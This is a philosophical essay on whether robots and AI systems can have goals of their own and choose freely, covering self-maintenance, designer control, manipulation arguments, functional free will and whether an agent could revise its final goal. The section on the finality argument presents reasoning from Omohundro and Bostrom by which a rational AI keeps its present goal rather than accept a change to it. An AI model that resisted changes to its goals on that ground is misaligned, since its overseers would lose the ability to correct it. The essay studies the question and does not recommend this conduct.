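In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that organisms can find new uses for objects, beyond any fixed list, and that programs can't. Psychologists use the word "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible for a particular creature. A shoe affords walking, but it can also hold a door open, kill a wasp or carry water, and nobody could list every use. On this argument, a program works only with the possibilities its code defines. It could never notice a use outside them, so it could never adopt that use as a goal.

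Boden made a related point in 1993, when she wrote that a creature's powers of perception can't be listed for all time, because evolution works without foreknowledge of which affordances will turn out to be relevant. She presented this as a limitation of the computer models of her day, whereas Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman see it as a limit on what any program could do.

Robots that learn their own representations put pressure on this argument. Suppose the example robot has a camera with 64 by 64 pixels, each with 256 levels of brightness. The number of different images it can register is:

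$$256^{64 \times 64} = 256^{4096} \approx 10^{9864}$$

The robot's engineers fixed the set of images it can receive, but they never went through them all. In many possible sequences of these images, the ball lies against the door and the door stays open. If the robot learns to treat those sequences as a group, and rolls the ball there when the door starts to close, it has found a use for the ball as a doorstop without anyone having to list that use in advance. The program therefore works within fixed possibilities for its raw readings, but it doesn't follow that someone has fixed what those readings can come to represent.

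Layzell's accidental radio is another problem for the argument, because it shows that a program connected to physical things can exploit properties it doesn't represent.

Two parts of the argument still hold. A robot can't respond to differences that its sensors never register, which is Cariani's point about new letters. It also needs a reason to pick out the doorstop from a vast number of useless arrangements. A cold animal has a reason to keep a door shut, whereas the curious robot will do it only while it can learn something from it. In this form, though, the argument is about having something at stake, and the claim about lists adds little.

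### Robots with something to lose

If the problem is that a robot has nothing at stake, engineers could try to build one that does. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), arguing that an intelligent machine should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, as living things do. They wanted to build such machines from soft materials, with controls that sense and regulate the machine's internal state.

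A soft robot that could tear would have more to lose than the robot with the bell. It might learn to avoid a sharp shelf because the shelf had already weakened its grip, a reason that comes from its own body and history. This would weaken the fourth premise of the enactive argument, especially if the robot also had to repair itself.

Vulnerability isn't enough to make a goal the robot's own, since a vase is vulnerable too, and breaking isn't bad for the vase. Adding sensors isn't enough either. A sensor turns a tear into a number, and that number affects the robot's behaviour only because of a rule the designers wrote. Man and Damasio could reply that evolution gave us a similar rule, and that pain is also a signal that a body produces about damage. Whether the robot has to feel the signal before anything can be bad for it is a question about consciousness, and we can't answer it by showing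 that the robot avoids shelves. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what would make a robot's interactions with the world meaningful for the robot, and looks for the answer in the continuity between life and mind.

### Is self-maintenance the right condition?

Critics can say that self-maintenance is neither sufficient nor necessary for owning a goal. The claim that it is not sufficient is easy to defend, because Di Paolo and Iizuka largely accept it. They describe chemical reactions that keep one another going in a cycle. Such a cycle is operationally closed, but they say it gives no basis for talk of behaviour or agency. An agent also has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

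The claim that self-maintenance is unnecessary goes against the second premise. A hunger striker acts against her body's needs, yet few goals are more clearly a person's own than hers. Di Paolo and Iizuka can explain this, because they hold that metabolism makes such values possible without determining what they are. But then something other than metabolism must make the hunger striker's goal hers, such as how it fits with everything else she cares about. It remains open whether a machine could have that without metabolism.

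An enactivist can reply that a system may have to maintain something other than its body. In Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, an organisation of sensing and acting maintains itself, and goals are temporary patterns towards which the activity tends. For example, if a person has fished every Sunday for thirty years, fishing helps sustain her way of life even if she throws back every fish.

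This version is easier for robots to meet, because skills can decay without practice. If the example robot forgot how to ring the bell, it would fail more often, and relearning would bring progress again. It might therefore keep returning to the bell and so preserve the skill. But preserving the skill would be a by-product. While the robot remembers how to ring the bell, its curiosity leads it to do other things, which is nearly the opposite of a self-sustaining habit.

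The enactive argument explains well why a flat battery matters so little to today's robots. It is less convincing as proof that they can't own any goal, because that conclusion depends on the second premise, and the hunger striker shows that owning a goal involves more than staying alive.

### Autonomy through other people

All these criteria define ownership by what is inside the robot. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, think this is a mistake for robots that work among people. They distinguish an independent agent, which rejects ties and rules, from an autonomous one, which lives by a law that it may share with others. A robot has to learn what is appropriate by dealing with people before anyone can sensibly leave it unsupervised.

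Their levels of autonomy resemble those of van Lier and colleagues, except that a robot on the middle level chooses among given tasks instead of dividing one into parts. They think intrinsic motivation can take a robot to the top level, where it discovers its own goals. But they acknowledge that people still install the ultimate goal, such as "be curious", and they consider robots that choose their own ultimate goals entirely hypothetical for now.

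They don't think designers could make such a robot safe by giving it a complete list of moral rules. The rules would conflict in some situations and miss others, and many apply only in particular cultures or go unspoken until someone breaks them. A robot bound by a long enough list would also become as predictable as an automatic machine. They think the robot should instead start with a few basic principles and learn the rest from the people around it.

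Suppose the example robot rings the bell at three in the morning, and its owner asks it to stop. If it only stores a rule against noise at night, it has accepted a constraint. If it also learns to notice when someone is resting, and starts looking for quiet things to practise, its goals reflect a custom it shares with its owner. Children acquire many of their goals this way, and we eventually regard those goals as the children's own.

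This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a robot's goals can't be its own if other people helped shape them, but it is less useful for deciding whether they are its own. A robot could learn its owner's preferences so thoroughly that it pursued nothing else, and Pianca and Santucci's account would need a further condition to distinguish that robot from one that had made the preferences its own. There is also little evidence so far. Pianca and Santucci report that most research on intrinsic motivation uses robots and artificial systems that practise with no people present.

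### The criteria compared

The robot with the bell passes some of these tests and fails others, and the two goals often get different results. Charging counts most clearly as the robot's own goal if ownership depends on bodily need, and the bell does if ownership depends on the robot's own history. People who agree on everything a robot does may therefore still disagree about whether it has "its own goals" because they care about different tests.

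| Criterion | What the robot must do | Charging | Ringing the bell | Does any existing robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own laws (Smithers) | Make the rules it follows, not just keep to them | No | Only for its working rules | None built by 1997; later robots make working rules under fixed standards |
| Degrees of control (Boden) | Act from experience, on self-generated mechanisms that it can reflect on or modify | Low | Higher | To some degree, but little on reflection |
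| Motivation (Luck and d'Inverno) | Generate goals from motivations, even installed ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it generates goals from built-in drives |
| Bodily stability (Haselager) | Get its goals from keeping its body stable | Yes | Only if this helps its body | Yes for energy, as with the robots of Steels |
| Enactive autonomy (Di Paolo and Iizuka, Froese and Ziemke) | Produce and sustain its own precarious organisation | Only a thin loop | No | No, according to Rafiee and Sutton |
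| New uses (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman) | Find uses that no fixed list contains | No | Disputed | Disputed, because some robots learn new representations |
| Vulnerable body (Man and Damasio) | Regulate a body that it can lose | In part | No | Only in part, because people do most of the upkeep |
| Interdependence (Pianca and Santucci) | Learn appropriate goals and conduct with other people | No | Only if people respond to it | In part; most curious robots practise without people |

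## Does having been designed rule out choice?

The robot with the bell picked its own goal, but it did so by a standard its engineers wrote. Samuel thought that any intentions a machine seems to have are really its programmer's, and many people hold some version of that view. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers fixed the standard by which the robot ranks its options.
2. Given that standard and the robot's circumstances, its program settles which option it takes.
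3. An agent doesn't really choose if someone or something else fixed the standard it chooses by.
4. Therefore, the robot doesn't really choose.

But the third premise applies to people too. Nobody chooses to like sugar or to fear heights. We get some of our standards from evolution and others from our upbringing, and a child who begins to question them has to use standards she already has. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, it would be impossible. A judge deciding whether to hold a man to a contract asks whether he was drunk or acting under compulsion when he signed, not whether he formed his own character.

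Anyone who thinks that people choose and robots don't therefore needs to find a relevant difference between the two histories.

### Designers have intentions

The usual suggestion is that engineers want something from a robot, whereas evolution wants nothing from us.

Being shaped by someone else's intentions doesn't always undermine choice. Parents often shape their children deliberately. Two bakers, for example, may raise their daughter to love baking so that she will take over the shop. If she grows up to love it and takes over the shop, most people would say that she chose to. A cause that nobody intended can still reduce someone's choice, as when a brain tumour makes a man gamble compulsively.

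A designer's continuing control is a better candidate for ruling out choice than the design itself. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett argued that the past causes what we do but doesn't control us, because a controller needs feedback and a way to make corrections. He compared us to a spacecraft that has drifted out of its engineers' reach. By this test, an engineer who built a robot arm last year controls it if she watches it over a network and resets its reward whenever she dislikes what it is doing, but not if she can no longer connect to it.

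Most robots, unlike most adults, are still within their makers' reach in this sense. This difference is real, but it depends on what the makers can still do, so it would disappear if they lost their connection to the robots.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Two well-known arguments against compatibilism concern agents whom somebody has manipulated or designed. Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

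In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagines that Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum isn't acting on an irresistible urge, he approves of his own desires, and he would have acted differently if he had had certain other reasons. Pereboom tells the story four times and changes only why Plum reasons selfishly. The last column below adds a counterpart for a robot arm:

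| Case | Why Plum reasons as he does | Robot counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his mental states directly by radio | An operator sends the arm its ranking of options at every step |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Engineers wrote the arm's reward before it started to run |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | A trainer shaped the arm's preferences during its first weeks |
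| 4 | Ordinary physical causes determined his character, and nobody planned it | The arm's reward came from an unplanned process |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't morally responsible in the first case. He then argues that no case differs from the next in a way that could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

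Alfred Mele's argument in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) involves only one designer and one intervention. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a particular event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into a person who brings it about, and assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman's body. The child, Ernie, becomes a thoughtful, self-controlled adult. Thirty years later he deliberates, concludes that a certain act is best and performs it, as Diana planned.

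Someone who thinks Ernie isn't free can argue that his zygote does not differ in any important way from an ordinary zygote in the same deterministic universe, since earlier events determine what the person who grows from either one will do. It would follow that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. Mele takes the argument seriously but does not commit himself to its conclusion.

Neither argument supports denying choice only to robots. Both depend on the claim that the planner makes no important difference. If that is right, an ordinary person in a deterministic world has no more choice than Plum or Ernie. If it is wrong, we have to say what difference the planner makes, and the case of the bakers' daughter suggests that a planner's intention isn't enough.

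Pereboom's conclusion is also about whether Plum deserves blame. He doesn't deny that Plum deliberates and decides. Even if his argument is sound, a designed robot could still choose in that ordinary sense.

### A particular act or a general drive

Diana designed Ernie to perform a particular act, whereas the arm's engineers gave it a general drive and did not plan for it to ring a bell. To see whether this matters, suppose an engineer copies Diana. She runs thousands of simulations until she finds a starting number for the arm's random choices that will make it ring the bell at noon on the thirtieth day. Her colleague rolls dice to pick a starting number for an identical arm and happens to get the same one.

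If the two tables are also identical, both arms will practise the same things for a month and ring their bells at the same moment, because each predicts that ringing its bell will lead to learning progress. If someone glued down the ball, each would look for another way to ring its bell. It is hard to believe that one arm chose to ring its bell and the other didn't.

But the engineer's intention does affect who is responsible for the result. If the ringing wakes a baby, she is to blame in a way that her colleague isn't, because she planned the noise. The ringing also serves her purpose as well as the arm's, whereas in her colleague's case it serves only the arm's.

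Van Lier and colleagues call a robot's autonomy decisional, not merely behavioural, when its designers install only a general drive and leave the goals open. But the distinction is a matter of degree. An engineer who installs a general drive and then puts a single toy within reach has nearly specified what the robot will do, and the AIBO's play mat was close to that arrangement.

### What the agent can do now

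Compatibilists usually judge an agent by how it works, whoever or whatever made it that way. They have two main ways of answering Pereboom.

Some say that Pereboom's first case differs from the rest because, if neuroscientists control Plum's states from moment to moment, he responds to their wishes instead of his own reasons. If White had offered him a fortune to spare her, he would have accepted only if the neuroscientists had let him. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* makes a stronger claim, that direct manipulation undermines an agent's ability to act intentionally at all. Pereboom later revised the case so that the scientists intervene only once, just before Plum starts to reason.

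Others, such as Michael McKenna, accept that the cases are alike but reason from the fourth case back to the first. McKenna argues that it isn't obvious that an ordinary person in the fourth case lacks responsibility, so if nothing important changes between the cases, we should be equally unsure about the first. The dispute then depends on which case we are more confident about, and for robots we have no confident judgment about either case to start from.

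John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a test that is easier to apply. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they say that a responsible agent acts from a process that can recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern and react to at least some of them. The process must also be the agent's own, which depends partly on its history.

The robot arm responds to some reasons. It changes its method if someone glues down the ball, and changes its goal when it stops improving. But it can't respond to the fact that a baby is asleep next door. If its owner told it about the baby, her words would just be more sounds to predict. The arm can change what it practises and how it pursues learning progress, but it can't treat anything as a reason against pursuing learning progress.

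In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt looked at what agents want to want. He compared two drug addicts, one who hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act, and one who is happy to have it. Frankfurt called a creature with no such attitudes to its own desires a "wanton". He also accepted that someone whose whole character came from a manipulator could be responsible for acting on it.

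The arm has no attitude to its curiosity, so by this criterion curiosity doesn't drive it against its will. Its engineers could add a program that checks whether curiosity has led to useful skills and adjusts curiosity's influence accordingly. It wouldn't matter to Frankfurt that engineers had written the program. But it isn't clear that such a program would amount to endorsement, since one thermostat can control another without approving of it.

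Dennett is the most favourable to robots. In a passage that List quotes, he describes people as collections of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If we can choose, then having mechanical parts doesn't rule out choice. He also thought that something is an agent if we can predict its behaviour well and in detail by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The arm is an agent in this sense to some extent, because assuming that it wants to ring the bell lets us predict that it will try its gripper if the ball is stuck.

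Dennett even thought that an agent could be free without being able to do otherwise. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. We still regard his stand as free. List thinks instead that Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Like Luther on Dennett's reading, the arm has no alternative. It can only seek learning progress, and it has no further values that would explain why.

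### Could a robot change its final standard?

If the ability to revise matters so much, we need to know whether a robot could revise the standard by which it judges everything else. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who both write about the long-term risks of AI, argue that a rational agent would normally have no reason to. Let *U* be its present standard and *V* a possible replacement. The agent has to decide now, so it evaluates both futures by *U*:

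$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } V] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average result the agent expects. Suppose a robot arm predicts that tomorrow it will earn 10 units of learning progress if it stays curious, or earn 2 units and ring the bell 500 times if it rewrites itself to value ringing. Its present standard counts only learning progress, so it stays curious.

Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, if others will only help an agent that truly shares their aims, adopting those aims might be the best way for it to achieve its original ones. Even then, the agent would be using its original aims to decide whether to change.

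The argument applies only to an agent that can predict what would happen if it changed its standard. The AIBO on the play mat looked one action ahead, and none of its actions could affect its reward. It kept its standard because it could not change it, not because it had compared the alternatives.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig calls this "the finality argument" and considers the objection that people do change their ultimate aims. Someone may give years to a political cause, for example, and then drop it for her family. Defenders of the argument reply that evolution left us with a muddle of instincts and social influences, so we never had a truly final goal to change. A well-programmed machine, they say, could have one. Totschnig thinks this reply is partly right. His main objection is that the finality argument wrongly assumes that an agent's goal is independent of its beliefs about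 the world.

Totschnig argues that beliefs affect what a goal means. Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the whole universe into paper clips. But if there is no paper left, and nobody to clip it, are the objects it makes still paper clips? Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone gave us an old instruction that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to decide what to do with the instruction. He says an AI that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for all practical purposes, determining its own goal.

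This argument is convincing for a robot whose owner gives it a purpose in words, such as keeping the kitchen usable, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose standard is a formula. The arm's program calculates "learning progress" by subtracting one average error from another. The arm never interprets the phrase, and nothing it comes to believe changes the formula.

Totschnig also argues that beliefs affect whether an agent accepts a goal as valid. An AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal needs the support of some value, so it would adopt only goals that its values supported. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

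I think Totschnig goes too far when he says we can be sure that an intelligent agent would revise its final goal. An agent might understand that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it, just as many people know why evolution gave them a taste for sugar and still eat cake. A belief about justification changes what an agent does only if the agent is responsive to such beliefs, and a designer could leave that responsiveness out. Totschnig's argument makes it plausible that some artificial agents could revise their final goals, but not that every intelligent one would.

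Totschnig accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on today's machines instead of on general intelligence like ours. Segerdahl (2022) questions whether projecting any human self-image onto future AI is a meaningful aim.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to Totschnig in the same journal, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that an agent might change its standard, but for a more practical reason. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that would never knowingly change its standard may change it by accident. The finality argument is also weaker for the many systems that settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid risky actions with a higher average return. But Dennis doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable standard, because a robot that always served humanity, and started or stopped making paper clips as people needed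 them, would look autonomous to most people.

### Revision, damage and drift

Dennis's accidental changes would give a robot a new standard, but not one it had adopted for a reason. Suppose that the arm stops seeking learning progress one morning and starts to prefer whatever makes the least noise. There are several ways this could have happened:

| Cause | What happened | What the change depended on |
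|---|---|---|
| Damage | A failing memory chip altered the reward formula | The fault |
| Retraining | The engineers rewrote the reward after a neighbour complained | The engineers' reasons |
| Drift | The arm learned part of its standard from examples, and small errors built up | The order and quality of the examples |
| Reasoned revision | The arm found that its ringing kept someone awake, and gave up its old standard because of that | The arm's own reasons |

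The arm might behave identically in all four cases. To tell them apart, researchers could remove the supposed reason, for instance by letting the arm discover that the neighbour has moved out. An arm that had revised its standard for that reason should reconsider, whereas a damaged one would stay quiet. A retrained arm would change back only if the engineers found out about the move and rewrote the reward again.

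Reasoned revision is also problematic, because the neighbour's sleep can be a reason for the arm only if the arm already gives some weight to other people's sleep. If it does, that concern was already part of its standard, and learning progress wasn't really final. Dennis considers a hierarchy in which higher standards adjust lower ones, but she expects Totschnig to object that the highest standard would still be fixed.

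People may avoid this problem because they have many standards and none always overrides the others. A woman can question her ambition because of her loyalty to her friends, and later question that loyalty because of her honesty. She always relies on some of her standards to judge the others, but she might eventually replace most of them. This mix of standards, which defenders of the finality argument call a muddle, may therefore make reasoned revision possible. A robot with several standards that could correct one another might be able to revise them in a similar way, though the AIBO and the joystick torso had only one standard, learning progress.

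### Functional free will

Some philosophers think that an artificial agent can have free will even if it can't revise its final goals. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, makes this claim for agents that combine a large language model with memory, planning and a way to act. He says an entity has "functional free will" if we can't understand and predict its behaviour without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

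Martela's two examples are a fictitious assassination drone called Spitenik and Voyager, a real program that plays Minecraft. Voyager proposes its own tasks, writes code to carry them out and stores the code that works. Its designers' instructions included the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, which is a general drive written in English.

Martela builds on List's account, which has three conditions. They apply to the arm as follows:

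- **Intentional agency:** the entity acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The arm's predictor works somewhat like a set of beliefs, and its chosen goal works like a desire.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action open to it. The arm could practise with the bell or with its gripper.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states make the difference to what it does. Without the goal of ringing the bell, the arm wouldn't have pushed the ball, and with that goal it would have pushed it in other similar circumstances too.

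The condition about alternatives seems to conflict with the fact that a program may be deterministic. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be two complete states of the arm's computer, σ the summary of a state in terms of beliefs and goals, and *f* the action that follows:

$$\sigma(m_1) = \sigma(m_2) = M, \qquad f(m_1) \neq f(m_2)$$

For example, *M* might be "the ball is on the left and the arm has no goal yet". If a counter in the computer's memory is at 4,117, the arm will turn to the bell, and if the counter is at 4,118, it will turn to its gripper. *M* allows both actions, although the complete state, which includes the counter, allows only one.

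Having several possible results under a coarse description isn't enough for choice, because a roulette wheel has them too. List therefore counts such alternatives as choice only when we have good reason to explain the thing as an agent. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because a simple mechanical account explains them just as well.

The arm is a borderline case. In a late-2024 draft, List required the agent-based explanation to be indispensable. The arm would probably fail that test, since its engineers could explain each movement from its stored attempts and its rule for choosing among them. The published version requires only good explanatory reasons, a test the arm is more likely to meet. The arm also shows more initiative than a chatbot, which usually waits for a prompt, because it starts a new activity when it finishes the last one. List treats initiative as a matter of degree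 and mentions robotic pets that might have it.

List's definition of free will doesn't require consciousness, unpredictability, a say in where one's goals came from, or the ability to change them. He says moral responsibility requires more than free will, including a capacity for moral thought. He is more cautious than Martela about existing systems, and says he aims to set out criteria, not to show that any current AI meets them. He also rejects Martela's contrast between "functional" and "physical" free will because it might suggest that the functional kind is inferior.

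### What critics say is missing

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that what List calls free will is only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed goals. On this view, a goal that a developer coded doesn't originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. Strong free will requires the ability to revise ultimate goals in light of values, and that ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride.

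It is reasonable to require that an agent be able to revise its goals, and the arm doesn't meet that requirement. The objection that its goals came from its designers is weaker, because our first goals didn't originate with us either. The paper also misreads List as treating high-level descriptions as summaries with no causal role. His third condition is that an agent's intentional states make a difference to its actions.

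*The six capacities of responsible autonomy* also sets a longer list of requirements, including a drive that comes from within the agent and the ability to govern itself by norms. A curiosity reward might count as the inner drive, but the arm has nothing that corresponds to governing itself by norms.

Keshet's objection in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) is about language models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that this randomness varies the output but doesn't make the model its author. For Keshet, a responsible agent has to treat its actions as its own and stand by them or disown them, and its thoughts have to mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading means something only to the people who use it, and Keshet thinks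 the same is true of a language model's output.

List would agree with Keshet that randomness isn't choice, but they disagree about whether an agent's states need to mean something to the agent. On this question, robots differ from the systems Keshet mainly has in mind. He argues partly that models trained only on text connect words with other words, never with the things they refer to. The arm has no words, but it has connected its movements with the sound of a bell by making them and listening. That answers his point about contact with the world, but it doesn't show that the sound means anything to the arm, because a thermometer is in contact with the world too.

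*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, by contrast, argues from the main philosophical theories of desire that realistic AI systems can want things for their own sake, without consciousness, emotions or anything like a full human mind. If so, the arm's curiosity might count, in a minimal sense, as one of the arm's own desires, even though engineers installed it.

Another objection, raised in *The Pragmatist Approach*, is that such claims could let developers escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. Martela draws the opposite lesson in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, where he says that developers pass on their own moral convictions to an AI and so need to know some moral philosophy. List's account wouldn't excuse developers in any case, since a dog that bites a postman may well have chosen to, but its owner is still responsible.
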